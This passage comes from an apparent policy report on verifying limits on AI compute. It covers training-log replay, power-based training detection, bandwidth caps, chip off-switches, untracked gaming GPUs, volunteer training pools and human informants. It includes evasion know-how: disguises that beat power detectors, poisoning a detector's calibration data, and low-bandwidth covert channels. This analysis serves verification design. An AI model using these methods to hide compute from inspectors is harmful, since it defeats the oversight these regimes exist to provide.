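To verify chip-hours, the verifier must know that the operator's log is true and complete. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test whether the log is true. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. A verifier could then re-run short stretches of the training and check whether they led from one snapshot to the next. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a recent version, in which the verifier replays a random sample of updates.

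*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, adapts the idea to rival governments and existing data centers. Devices on the network cables compute hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers at the site. The operator, the verifier and a third party each repeat the work on hardware they trust, and a verdict leaves the site only if all three agree.

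Their results have to match exactly, which is difficult because chips round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inference on Nvidia hardware can be reproduced to the last bit without slowing it down. The operator must avoid operations whose order varies between runs, and must log details such as the exact weights and how many requests the chips processed together. Checking enough samples would take only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, whatever the size of the site.

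As with serial numbers, if 300 random checks of the log find nothing wrong, a verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of it is false. At the example site, 1% is still about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so it would be worth doing 3,000 checks, which by Cankaya's figures would lower that limit to 0.1%.

But sampling the log can't reveal work that the operator never logged. Cankaya would therefore require the operator to explain all traffic leaving each monitored group of chips, and would use filters and jamming to keep any secret signals below a kilobit per second. At that rate, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, would take about 35 years. But a kilobit per second could still carry about 20 words of text a second, which might be enough for someone who wanted only a few answers from a forbidden model.

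Another option is to fill the chips' memory with random data and check that the data is there. Any hidden training run would lose its progress unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives.

Much of this system does not exist yet. Nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from a neighboring server's. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data and the monitored group may have to include the whole cluster.

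Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, could eventually replace the isolated computers, but they are still slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The same chip can run the pass itself in less than a second.

### Recognizing training from power use

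Power measurements could help find work that is missing from the log. In large training runs, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell workloads apart this way if a state was trying to disguise them, but tests in 2026 have been more encouraging.

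Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power and temperature. An operator can falsify these unless the hardware protects them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but gave the detector only examples of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center.

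| Test | Hardware | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy overall | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy overall | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of 5-second windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% detected over a day |

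The disguise that worked best against the first two detectors hides brief updates to a small part of a model among long stretches of inference. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%. In the data center study, the best disguise required 93–267% more computing to train a small model equally well. If the same increase applied to large models, the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of unverified work would achieve as much as about 2–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, which is still above the European Union's threshold.

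Kimpson's results are impressive, but they come from one GPU and a very small model. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if one every 8.8 hours were typical, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for alarms from many chips together.

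The operator could also sabotage the detector while inspectors were recording examples of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector completely miss one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would not have found the problem by testing the detector on undisguised training, which it still recognized.

In the simulated data center, the training run uses 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The results therefore suggest that a meter would probably detect training on all 100,000 chips for 18 days, but they don't show that it would detect training on 5,000 chips all year while the other 95,000 served customers.

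Recognizing that chips are being used for training also does not show whether the training is permitted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less useful as developers get more out of inference. Reinforcement learning already blurs this distinction. About 80% of the computing in the INTELLECT-2 training run went into generating attempts, which would have looked like inference.

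### How much work the energy allows

A verifier could instead estimate how much computing a site's energy would allow, whatever the chips were doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this estimate is imprecise because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

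Suppose that declared work could honestly cost anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0 picojoules per operation, and hidden work can cost as little as 0.5. An operator who does the declared work at 0.8 but lets the verifier assume 1.0 has 0.2 picojoules to spare for each declared operation:

(1.0 − 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 hidden operations per declared operation

The chips also need enough free time to do the hidden work. The researchers calculated from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule they tried hid at least 41%.

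If the verifier could also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9% of peak capacity. If that held for 100,000 H100s, it would allow 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations a year, about three times the unverified work in the example. This is a cautious upper limit, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity has the value that most favors the cheat. It also assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier cannot confirm with a power meter without re-running some of the work.

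### Limiting what chips can do

Some methods restrict chips so that the verifier has less to check. Scher and Thiergart favor limits on bandwidth between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a connection to everything else that is fast enough to send text and too slow to share a large training run. One such group could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The 5,000 unverified chips could then do 39 separate small runs instead of one large one.

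Better methods of distributed training weaken this bandwidth limit. A connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 200,000 words a second, but would take 31 hours to send an update for a 70-billion-parameter model. If the groups of chips exchanged updates only every 500 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take 19 minutes, which a patient operator could tolerate. To prevent such training, the limit would have to be close to the bandwidth that customers' text needs, and it still would not stop forbidden inference.

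Secure add-on hardware could check more. In designs known as FlexHEGs, a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory or controls which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the broader framework as at an early design stage. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same complex chip, partly because researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing how its silicon was treated, without adding any circuits.

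Switching chips off enforces a rule more than it checks how chips are used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing, in which each chip could perform a fixed number of operations before it stopped or slowed down, unless a regulator renewed its license. A one-month license for an H100 at 40% utilization would allow about 10²¹ FLOP. The chip could use all of that for forbidden work, but a smuggled chip would become nearly useless within about a month, so a verifier would have less reason to search for it.

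Chips already in use have no such license. A firmware update could add an off-switch sooner than a new chip design could, but an attacker might defeat it by physically tampering with a single weak point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into each future chip.

### What location is worth without use checks

Scher and Thiergart would first locate chips, then rule out sites that could not support a large training run and check how the remaining sites use their chips. On this view, knowing where chips are helps even before methods for checking their use are ready, because it leaves fewer chips unaccounted for. Rahman and Tajdari instead emphasize that registration and location are "insufficient unless the regulator understands what the chips are doing".

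How much inspectors can verify from chip locations alone depends on the rule. If chips have to stay switched off, inspectors only need to find them and confirm that they draw no power. If the rule limits training, a list of locations shows how many chip-hours the operator has to explain, but not whether the explanation is true.

The two views also have different implications for site searches. Suppose a state declares 10 million H100e and hides another 300,000. The table shows how much compute it could use for forbidden work.

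| Declared chip-hours verified | Unverified at declared sites (H100e) | Hidden (H100e) | Hidden share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 | 300,000 | 3% |
| 95% | 500,000 | 300,000 | 38% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 75% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 300,000 | 97% |

Without use checks, finding every secret site would remove only 3% of the capacity that the state could misuse, and the state would have little reason to build secret sites. That supports Rahman and Tajdari's concern. Better use checks make site searches more valuable because they push cheating out of the declared data centers. Once the verifier can account for 99% of declared chip-hours, most of the capacity that the state could still misuse is hidden.

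The effect of finding a secret site also depends on what inspectors do next. If they only record its chips, the state can keep using them for forbidden work. If they verify what the chips compute during 95% of their running time, only 15,000 of the 300,000 H100e remain available for that work.

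## Gaming GPUs, older accelerators and other untracked compute

A chip record covers only the devices that its rules define as AI chips, and usually only above some minimum quantity. That leaves out devices below the legal definition, accelerators sold before registration began, and AI chips in groups too small to report. Most of this hardware is legal. It adds to U, the stock of unaccounted compute, but a search for secret data centers would find little of it, because most gaming cards are in people's homes.

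### Where the rules draw the line

US export rules judge one chip at a time. Scher and Thiergart list the criteria as total performance, performance density (performance relative to the chip's size) and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. The rules measure performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100:

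990 × 16 = 15,840

The October 2023 version of the rules covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, as well as some weaker data center chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so exporters needed a license to sell it to China. Most gaming cards were below the 4,800 threshold. Export rules also don't track how many cards people own in the United States.

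MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require any group of chips with more than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power to be in a declared facility. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that wasn't designed for AI but works well for it, so a warehouse of gaming cards would count. The draft measures a group by its combined total processing performance (TPP), so the limit is about 48 RTX 4090s, but matching 16 H100s in the 16-bit format common in training would take about 96.

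Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI also chose 16 to fit the limits on training in its draft. The draft requires developers to get approval for training above 10²² FLOP and bans training above 10²⁴. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second.

The fit is worse for further training of existing models, which the draft limits to 10²³ FLOP. The same 16 chips could perform that much training in 73 days. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download many of them. An unmonitored group of chips could therefore break this limit within a few months.

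### How much computing the tail contains

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and they leave out gaming GPUs and Nvidia's self-driving car chips. The tracked total was about 15.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at the same rate in 2026, it is now roughly 40 million H100e.

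The untracked devices are much harder to count. The numbers of devices in the table are assumptions, meant only to show the likely scale.

| Untracked devices | Assumed number | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs in use | 150 million | 0.05 | 7,500,000 |
| A100s sold before 2022 and still working | 1 million | 0.32 | 320,000 |
| V100s (Nvidia's 2017 model) still working | 1 million | 0.13 | 130,000 |
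| AI chips in groups below 16 H100e | 1% of the tracked stock | – | 400,000 |

Untracked compute totals about 8 million H100e, equal to a fifth of the tracked stock. Nearly all of it is gaming cards, so halving or doubling the number of cards would change the total to about 5 million or 16 million. The estimate counts each gaming card as 0.05 H100e, the speed of a mid-range card from the early 2020s.

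Older data center chips add little to the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that chips sold in the last two years would make up most of that capacity even if chips never wore out. A chip probably lasts three to six years, so many of those sold before 2022 are near the end of their lives.

Untracked compute may be larger relative to tracked compute in China than elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Gaming cards are probably spread more evenly across countries. If China has a fifth of them, its gaming cards add up to 1.5 million H100e, more than a third of its tracked stock of around 4 million.

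### Why most of it could not train a large model

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 4090 has 24, while many gaming cards have only 8 or 12. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so even a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 128 gigabytes. For its Pluralis-8B run, the company Pluralis split the model into seven stages and gave each contributor only one, but it still required cards with at least 24 gigabytes. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant trained a whole copy of the model, which takes more than a terabyte by the same rule. That helps explain why Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight data center GPUs.

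Suppose 3% of the 150 million gaming cards have enough memory, and each is worth 0.25 H100e:

4.5 million × 0.25 ≈ 1.1 million H100e

Memory alone has then removed about 85% of the gaming total.

Slow links reduce it further. Avraham and colleagues calculate that sending one block of a large model over a 200-megabit home connection can take up to about a minute. Contributors therefore shared a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, and the system compressed the traffic between stages a hundredfold. The contributors' stages still achieved only about 20% of their rated speed, compared with 36–39% for the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran entirely on its own machines. Some of this gap arose because Pluralis deliberately kept spare capacity in the contributors' stages in case people left.

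Adding machines also brings diminishing returns because separately trained copies drift apart. Epoch AI extrapolates that training 10,000 copies this way would take about six times as much computing as a central run of the same quality. During the Pluralis-8B run, the last stage was the bottleneck, but Pluralis didn't add machines to it because more copies would have increased the drift.

Gaming cards use more electricity than data center chips for the same work. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the H100 has three times the TPP. The gaming card therefore uses nearly twice as much electricity per operation, or almost four times as much in the 16-bit format.

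Home computers are unreliable too. Pluralis had room for about 60 contributors at a time and recorded 607 departures in 40 days, so the average stay was less than four days. Many of those departures may have happened because owners wanted their computers back. A state that owned its cards would lose far fewer of them, though it would still have to replace those that failed.

### What pooled consumer hardware has trained

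Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs by the company. The table adds Covenant-72B for comparison. Pluralis measured the FLOP for Pluralis-8B, and the other FLOP figures are estimates based on parameter and token counts.

| Run | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines, plus Pluralis's own |
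| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home and rented GPUs |
| Covenant-72B, reported March 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Data center GPUs |

Pluralis-8B is the largest of the three, and "consumer hardware" describes it only loosely. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of the contributors' machines. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data center card. At its peak the whole pool, including Pluralis's own machines, could perform 39,749 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

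39,749 ÷ 990 ≈ 40 H100e

It was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster, so it did the work of about 25 H100s, or 0.5% of a 5,000-chip cluster.

Volunteers could supply much more hardware than this. Pluralis received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the European Union's threshold. This assumes that training would keep the cards as busy as the protein simulations did. If drift between copies of the model made training six times less efficient, the resulting model would be only as good as one trained centrally with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

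Reinforcement learning may suit home computers better, because separate machines can generate the attempts that the model learns from, which often takes over 90% of a run's time. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes using Apple computers to generate attempts while a data center GPU updated the model. Macs have more memory for a model than consumer graphics cards. They would not appear in a record of AI chips or in a count of gaming cards.

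### Falling compute requirements

The tail matters more each year because better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability. At the threefold annual rate that MIRI's draft takes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, a job that now needs 100,000 H100e would shrink as follows:

| Years from now | H100e needed | Equivalent in RTX 4090s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
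| 2 | 11,100 | 33,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 3,700 |
| 6 | 140 | 410 |
| 8 | 15 | 46 |

After eight years, the job fits on a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. Cheaper hardware speeds this up for anyone on a fixed budget. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. Scher and Thiergart report that each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. If that continues and the computing requirement falls threefold a year, the hardware for the same job would cost about $13 million after four years.

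The threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023 and estimated that the requirement takes between 5 and 14 months to halve. After four years, the job could therefore need from 130 to 9,300 H100e. Small pools would also gain less if most improvements pay off only in very large training runs. But progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold by itself.

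Untracked compute is shrinking as a share of all AI compute. If it stayed at 8 million H100e while the tracked stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would fall from a fifth of that stock to about 3% in two years. But as with chips hidden before an agreement, a smaller share offers little reassurance if a particular AI capability is dangerous no matter who has it.

### Lower thresholds, buy-backs and bulk purchases

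The most direct response is to lower the threshold as compute requirements fall. MIRI suggests that it might have to drop from 16 H100e to 8. Keeping up with a threefold annual improvement would lower it to 0.2 H100e after four years, less than a single RTX 4090. MIRI expects clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

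A threshold that low would also mean monitoring people's homes. MIRI doubts that this is possible and considers it morally undesirable. Scher and Thiergart also worry about privacy. Cost alone is a strong argument against it, since most of the 150 million gaming cards on a register would lack the memory to join even a run like Pluralis-8B.

Governments could buy the hardware instead. MIRI notes that the United States could take chips for public purposes if it compensated their owners. Scher and Thiergart suggest a gentler option of giving universities and small companies tax incentives or other support to move their chips into large data centers, where the owners could keep using them remotely. This would work best for older data center chips, which have fewer owners and high running costs. Buying back gaming cards would be much less effective. Buying 4.5 million cards at the RTX 4090's launch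 price of about $1,600 would cost $7.2 billion, and their owners could spend the money on newer cards.

Monitoring bulk purchases is cheaper and less intrusive. MIRI's draft would have governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips, and its notes suggest starting at 1 H100e, or about three RTX 4090s. A higher threshold might be enough for gaming cards, because it takes about 15,000 RTX 4090s to match the TPP of 5,000 H100s. Computer makers, internet cafés and film studios also buy cards in bulk, so some reports would be false alarms. Sales records would also miss many secondhand cards, and a patient buyer could split a large order among many shops.

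Accepting the risk from cards that stay in people's homes looks reasonable at present, since the largest of Pluralis's runs did the work of only 25 H100s. That may change soon, because pools of consumer cards could match 5,000 H100s in less than two years if they grew 20-fold a year, as internet training runs in general had been doing by late 2025. MIRI would try to keep untracked chips harmless by banning research that makes training more efficient. It admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without such limits the choice may eventually be between monitoring home computers and leaving a dangerous amount of computing power unmonitored.

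### Purchases, buildings or people

A project that gathered gaming cards in one place would probably be detected first through its purchases. The cards for a 5,000 H100e cluster would cost only about $24 million, against more than $150 million for H100s, so the number of cards ordered would be more noticeable than the amount spent. Satellite searches could also find the building. If servers and cooling added the same proportion of power as in an H100 cluster, the site would draw nearly 12 megawatts instead of 6. Satellite searches become reliable at about 10 megawatts, at least for sites that nobody is hiding.

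A volunteer pool needs no bulk purchase or special building, since each home uses only a few hundred extra watts. But the organizer has to recruit people, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or state intelligence to discover any large attempt to pool consumer hardware. Volunteers might not know what they were helping to train, however. In Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, for example, no contributor has the whole model.

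The organizer is also easier to regulate than the volunteers. Contributors' machines in Agora exchange data directly with each other, but a single service run by Pluralis approves each machine and issues it credentials that soon expire. If a government shut that service down, no new machines could join, and the existing ones would lose access as their credentials ran out.

MIRI's draft is written for training runs at a single facility. It requires inspectors to be physically present there before they approve a run above 10²² FLOP. Pluralis-8B used three times that much computing and had no single facility, so inspectors would have had to go to Pluralis instead.

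## State evaders and private evaders

Pluralis is a company, so a government could order it to stop a training run or admit inspectors. A government that cheats, however, can give orders to the officials who keep the records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* addresses both kinds of evader, as well as evaders with far fewer resources. Its three examples are a secret national project with excellent security, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and rogue academics.

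### What each evader controls

A state can falsify official records and keep inspectors out of military sites. Even MIRI's draft treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive data centers, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring.

A company has to buy almost everything for a large cluster from somebody else, including the chips, the power connection and the cooling equipment, and it probably needs a lender and an insurer. A government can demand records from each of these suppliers, and the company's employees can resign and talk.

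Private evaders can still have more money than the agency that polices them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all US export controls.

| Evader | Records it can falsify | What usually limits its covert computing |
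|---|---|---|
| State that makes its own chips | Registry, customs, grid and factory records | Facility detection, unless it can use sites too small to find |
| State that imports its chips | Registry, customs and grid records | Chip accounting, through foreign sellers |
| Company whose government enforces the rules | Its own books | Chip accounting |
| Company whose government shelters it | Its own books, with little risk of an audit | Chip accounting, through foreign sellers |
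| State outside the agreement | All its domestic records | The supply of chips |
| Criminal group | Shipping papers and front companies' books | Chips and skilled staff |

A state with unaudited fabs can soon have more hidden chips than it can safely run, so the search for sites limits how much it can compute in secret. A state that imports its chips can hide a small stock fairly easily on land it controls, but it can't alter a foreign seller's records, so chip tracking limits it. These are the typical cases, but facility detection would also limit an importing state that hid a very large stock before the agreement.

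Hidden chips and hidden sites are both hard for a company to get, but checking a seller's list takes much less work than searching every building. Instead of hiding chips or sites, a company could misuse its registered chips or rent someone else's, which neither chip accounting nor a site search would detect.

### Sheltered companies, outsiders and criminals

Some companies evade a foreign rule that their own government doesn't enforce. Export-controlled chips are sold openly in China, for example, where CNAS found 132 listings in an incomplete search of three online marketplaces. A Chinese company that buys these chips has no reason to hide them from its landlord or power company, and neither has any duty to tell the United States.

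The useful records are therefore outside China, and the best time to check them is before the sale, because once a chip reaches a government that won't help, American investigators can do little except look for it from outside. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the November rule puts much more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centers in other countries.

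A treaty could make a government responsible for evaders it shelters. MIRI's draft treaty bans states from assisting prohibited AI research, including by funding it, hosting it or providing chips. In the draft's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. All three governments would have to stop their part of the work, so none could say that the violation happened elsewhere.

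A state outside the agreement does not have to declare anything and can build its data centers openly. It is limited by the number of chips it already has, can make or can obtain. The draft agreement would normally deny it AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could ban that too.

Members could also threaten the outsider. The draft starts with measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans, and allows cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes as a last resort. If the outsider takes those threats seriously, it has a reason to hide its data centers, and finding them becomes important again.

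One reader of MIRI's proposal asked how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels are rich and hard to defeat, and the reader expected that a ban would leave many GPUs with no legal use and that some AI researchers would be willing to work for a cartel. MIRI replied that monitored chips could keep running existing models, so the chips would still have a legal market. It also pointed out that few people know how to build frontier models, and it expected social pressure and government action to deter most of them from joining a cartel.

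The point about expertise is persuasive. The point about chips depends on how well monitoring works, because the draft requires owners to switch chips off if the verifier can't tell what they are computing. Warehouses full of idle chips would tempt thieves and corrupt guards. A cartel that controls territory could also bribe or frighten local officials into ignoring a data center, much as a state could order them to. But it can't make chips, so it would have to buy or steal them from people who might be undercover police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests sting operations to catch chip owners willing to supply covert projects.

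### What people can reveal

A satellite can show that a building exists, but the people who work there may know what is inside. Baker and colleagues list people who might know about a hidden cluster, including its engineers, the officials who ordered it, construction and security staff, suppliers, and finance and procurement staff.

The paper describes three ways to learn from these people. Whistleblowers reveal a violation deliberately, interviewees may reveal one by mistake, and intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the suspect's cooperation. Other countries can rarely check intelligence, so a government that accuses a rival may have to choose between exposing its source and asking everyone to take its word.

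The number of people matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to the first version of Google's Gemini. Suppose each had a 0.1% chance of reporting a violation in any year, independently of the others:

1 − 0.999²⁸⁷ ≈ 25%

1 − 0.999¹²⁵⁴ ≈ 71%

With 30 people, the chance would be 3%, and a state would choose them for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people who work on AI, though data centers will still need builders and maintenance staff.

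Interviews are harder to arrange when the government is the suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but a cheating government could use that role to intimidate the researcher.

Baker and colleagues propose a better method, in which the government would regularly send many relevant employees to a building that the verifier had secured. Every visit would last the same length of time so that informants wouldn't stand out. The government might send impostors, but the verifier could check the visitors' identities against publications and social media, and any impostor could tell the verifier about the deception.

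These visits would cover only people the verifier knew about, so they would miss the staff of a secret project. Their absence from other work might be a clue that the project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. MIRI's draft calls for tracking the employment of researchers who had worked on restricted topics. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow.

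### Protecting informants

A company deters informants mainly with money and the threat of dismissal. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

US law gives such people uneven protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Laws protecting private employees generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, which often exclude AI risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the federal act's broader standard to AI company employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text,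 with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both were still proposals in August, as was the Great American AI Act, a broader draft with its own whistleblower rules.

California's 2025 law on frontier models protects some informants. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who discovered an unexplained cluster might struggle to show that it posed a danger of that size. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

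If the law required companies to register their chips, an informant could report unregistered chips without proving that they were dangerous. Chip smuggling is already illegal, so CNAS focuses on giving people a reason to report it. It proposes that Congress pay informants a share of the penalties and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf. A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would create a reward program for informants.

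The model is the whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The program had paid out over $2.2 billion by late 2024, from which CNAS infers $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. CNAS thinks some smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million, which would earn an informant at least $20 million at the SEC's rates. But the government has to collect the money first, and a foreign shell company may have none. To discourage false reports, Baker and colleagues propose paying only when investigators can independently confirm the allegation.

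Someone who exposes a state's evasion risks prison or worse, and so does their family. MIRI notes that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from their own government. MIRI's draft would treat retaliation as a violation, cancel secrecy agreements that block reports, and offer asylum and safe travel to informants and their families. Asylum has precedents in US law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

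Asylum is probably the most valuable of these protections, because a government that hides chips may also break a promise not to punish informants. But asylum helps only people who can leave the country. MIRI hesitates over cash rewards because other governments may see them as payment for betraying one's country.

### How often insiders expose secret programs

Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Nobody seems to have counted how many secret state programs insiders exposed, and a count would be hard to interpret because agencies often conceal whether a discovery came from a person or an intercepted message.

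The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging example. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon after set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. By a later defector's account, it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Western governments had suspicions but learned the program's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

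Suppose Biopreparat had an average of 15,000 staff over 15 years, or 225,000 person-years, before that one defection. Each person's yearly chance of defecting was then about 0.0004%. At that rate, a project with 287 people would have a 0.13% chance of exposure in a year, about 200 times lower than in the example above. The chance is probably higher for an AI project, because many Biopreparat employees didn't know its real purpose and few Soviet citizens could travel abroad. Biopreparat is still a good reason not to assume that a large secret program will leak quickly.

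The speed of detection matters more for AI than it did for Biopreparat. A covert project with 100,000 H100s could finish a large training run in about a month, so an informant who came forward after a few years might reveal only what the state had already built.

### Using a treaty regime against companies

Scher and Thiergart designed their methods for agreements between states, but they think many would also work for domestic regulation. For large clusters, a regime strong enough for states would mostly catch private evaders without extra measures, since a record complete enough to reveal 5,000 chips hidden by a government would also reveal 5,000 hidden by a company.

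A small private project, by contrast, may need only a few chips to develop a new algorithm. A treaty aimed at clusters of thousands of chips would not cover a researcher with eight H100s, and neither would MIRI's much stricter threshold.

A treaty is also poorly suited to policing companies. MIRI's draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so each one used on a suspected smuggler leaves one fewer for suspicious military bases. A domestic regulator can get search warrants and has no such quota.

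MIRI points to American nuclear plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors. Two inspectors at each of 500 AI data centers would cost $200 million a year, assuming $200,000 per inspector. That is little compared with the price of the data centers, but more than the Bureau of Industry and Security's entire 2025 budget of $191 million.

Intrusion is a stronger objection. The methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* include auditors inside companies, monitoring software on employees' computers, and lie detectors. The paper warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Most companies would obey a ban without these methods. The paper informally estimates that criminalizing frontier AI research would by itself cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level.

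### Extending company rules to states

Governments could instead start with companies, over which they already have legal powers, and extend the system to one another later. Domestic regulators rely on a national chip registry, utility bills, customs data, court orders and a hotline for informants. These work because the companies don't control them, but a government suspected of evasion controls all five.

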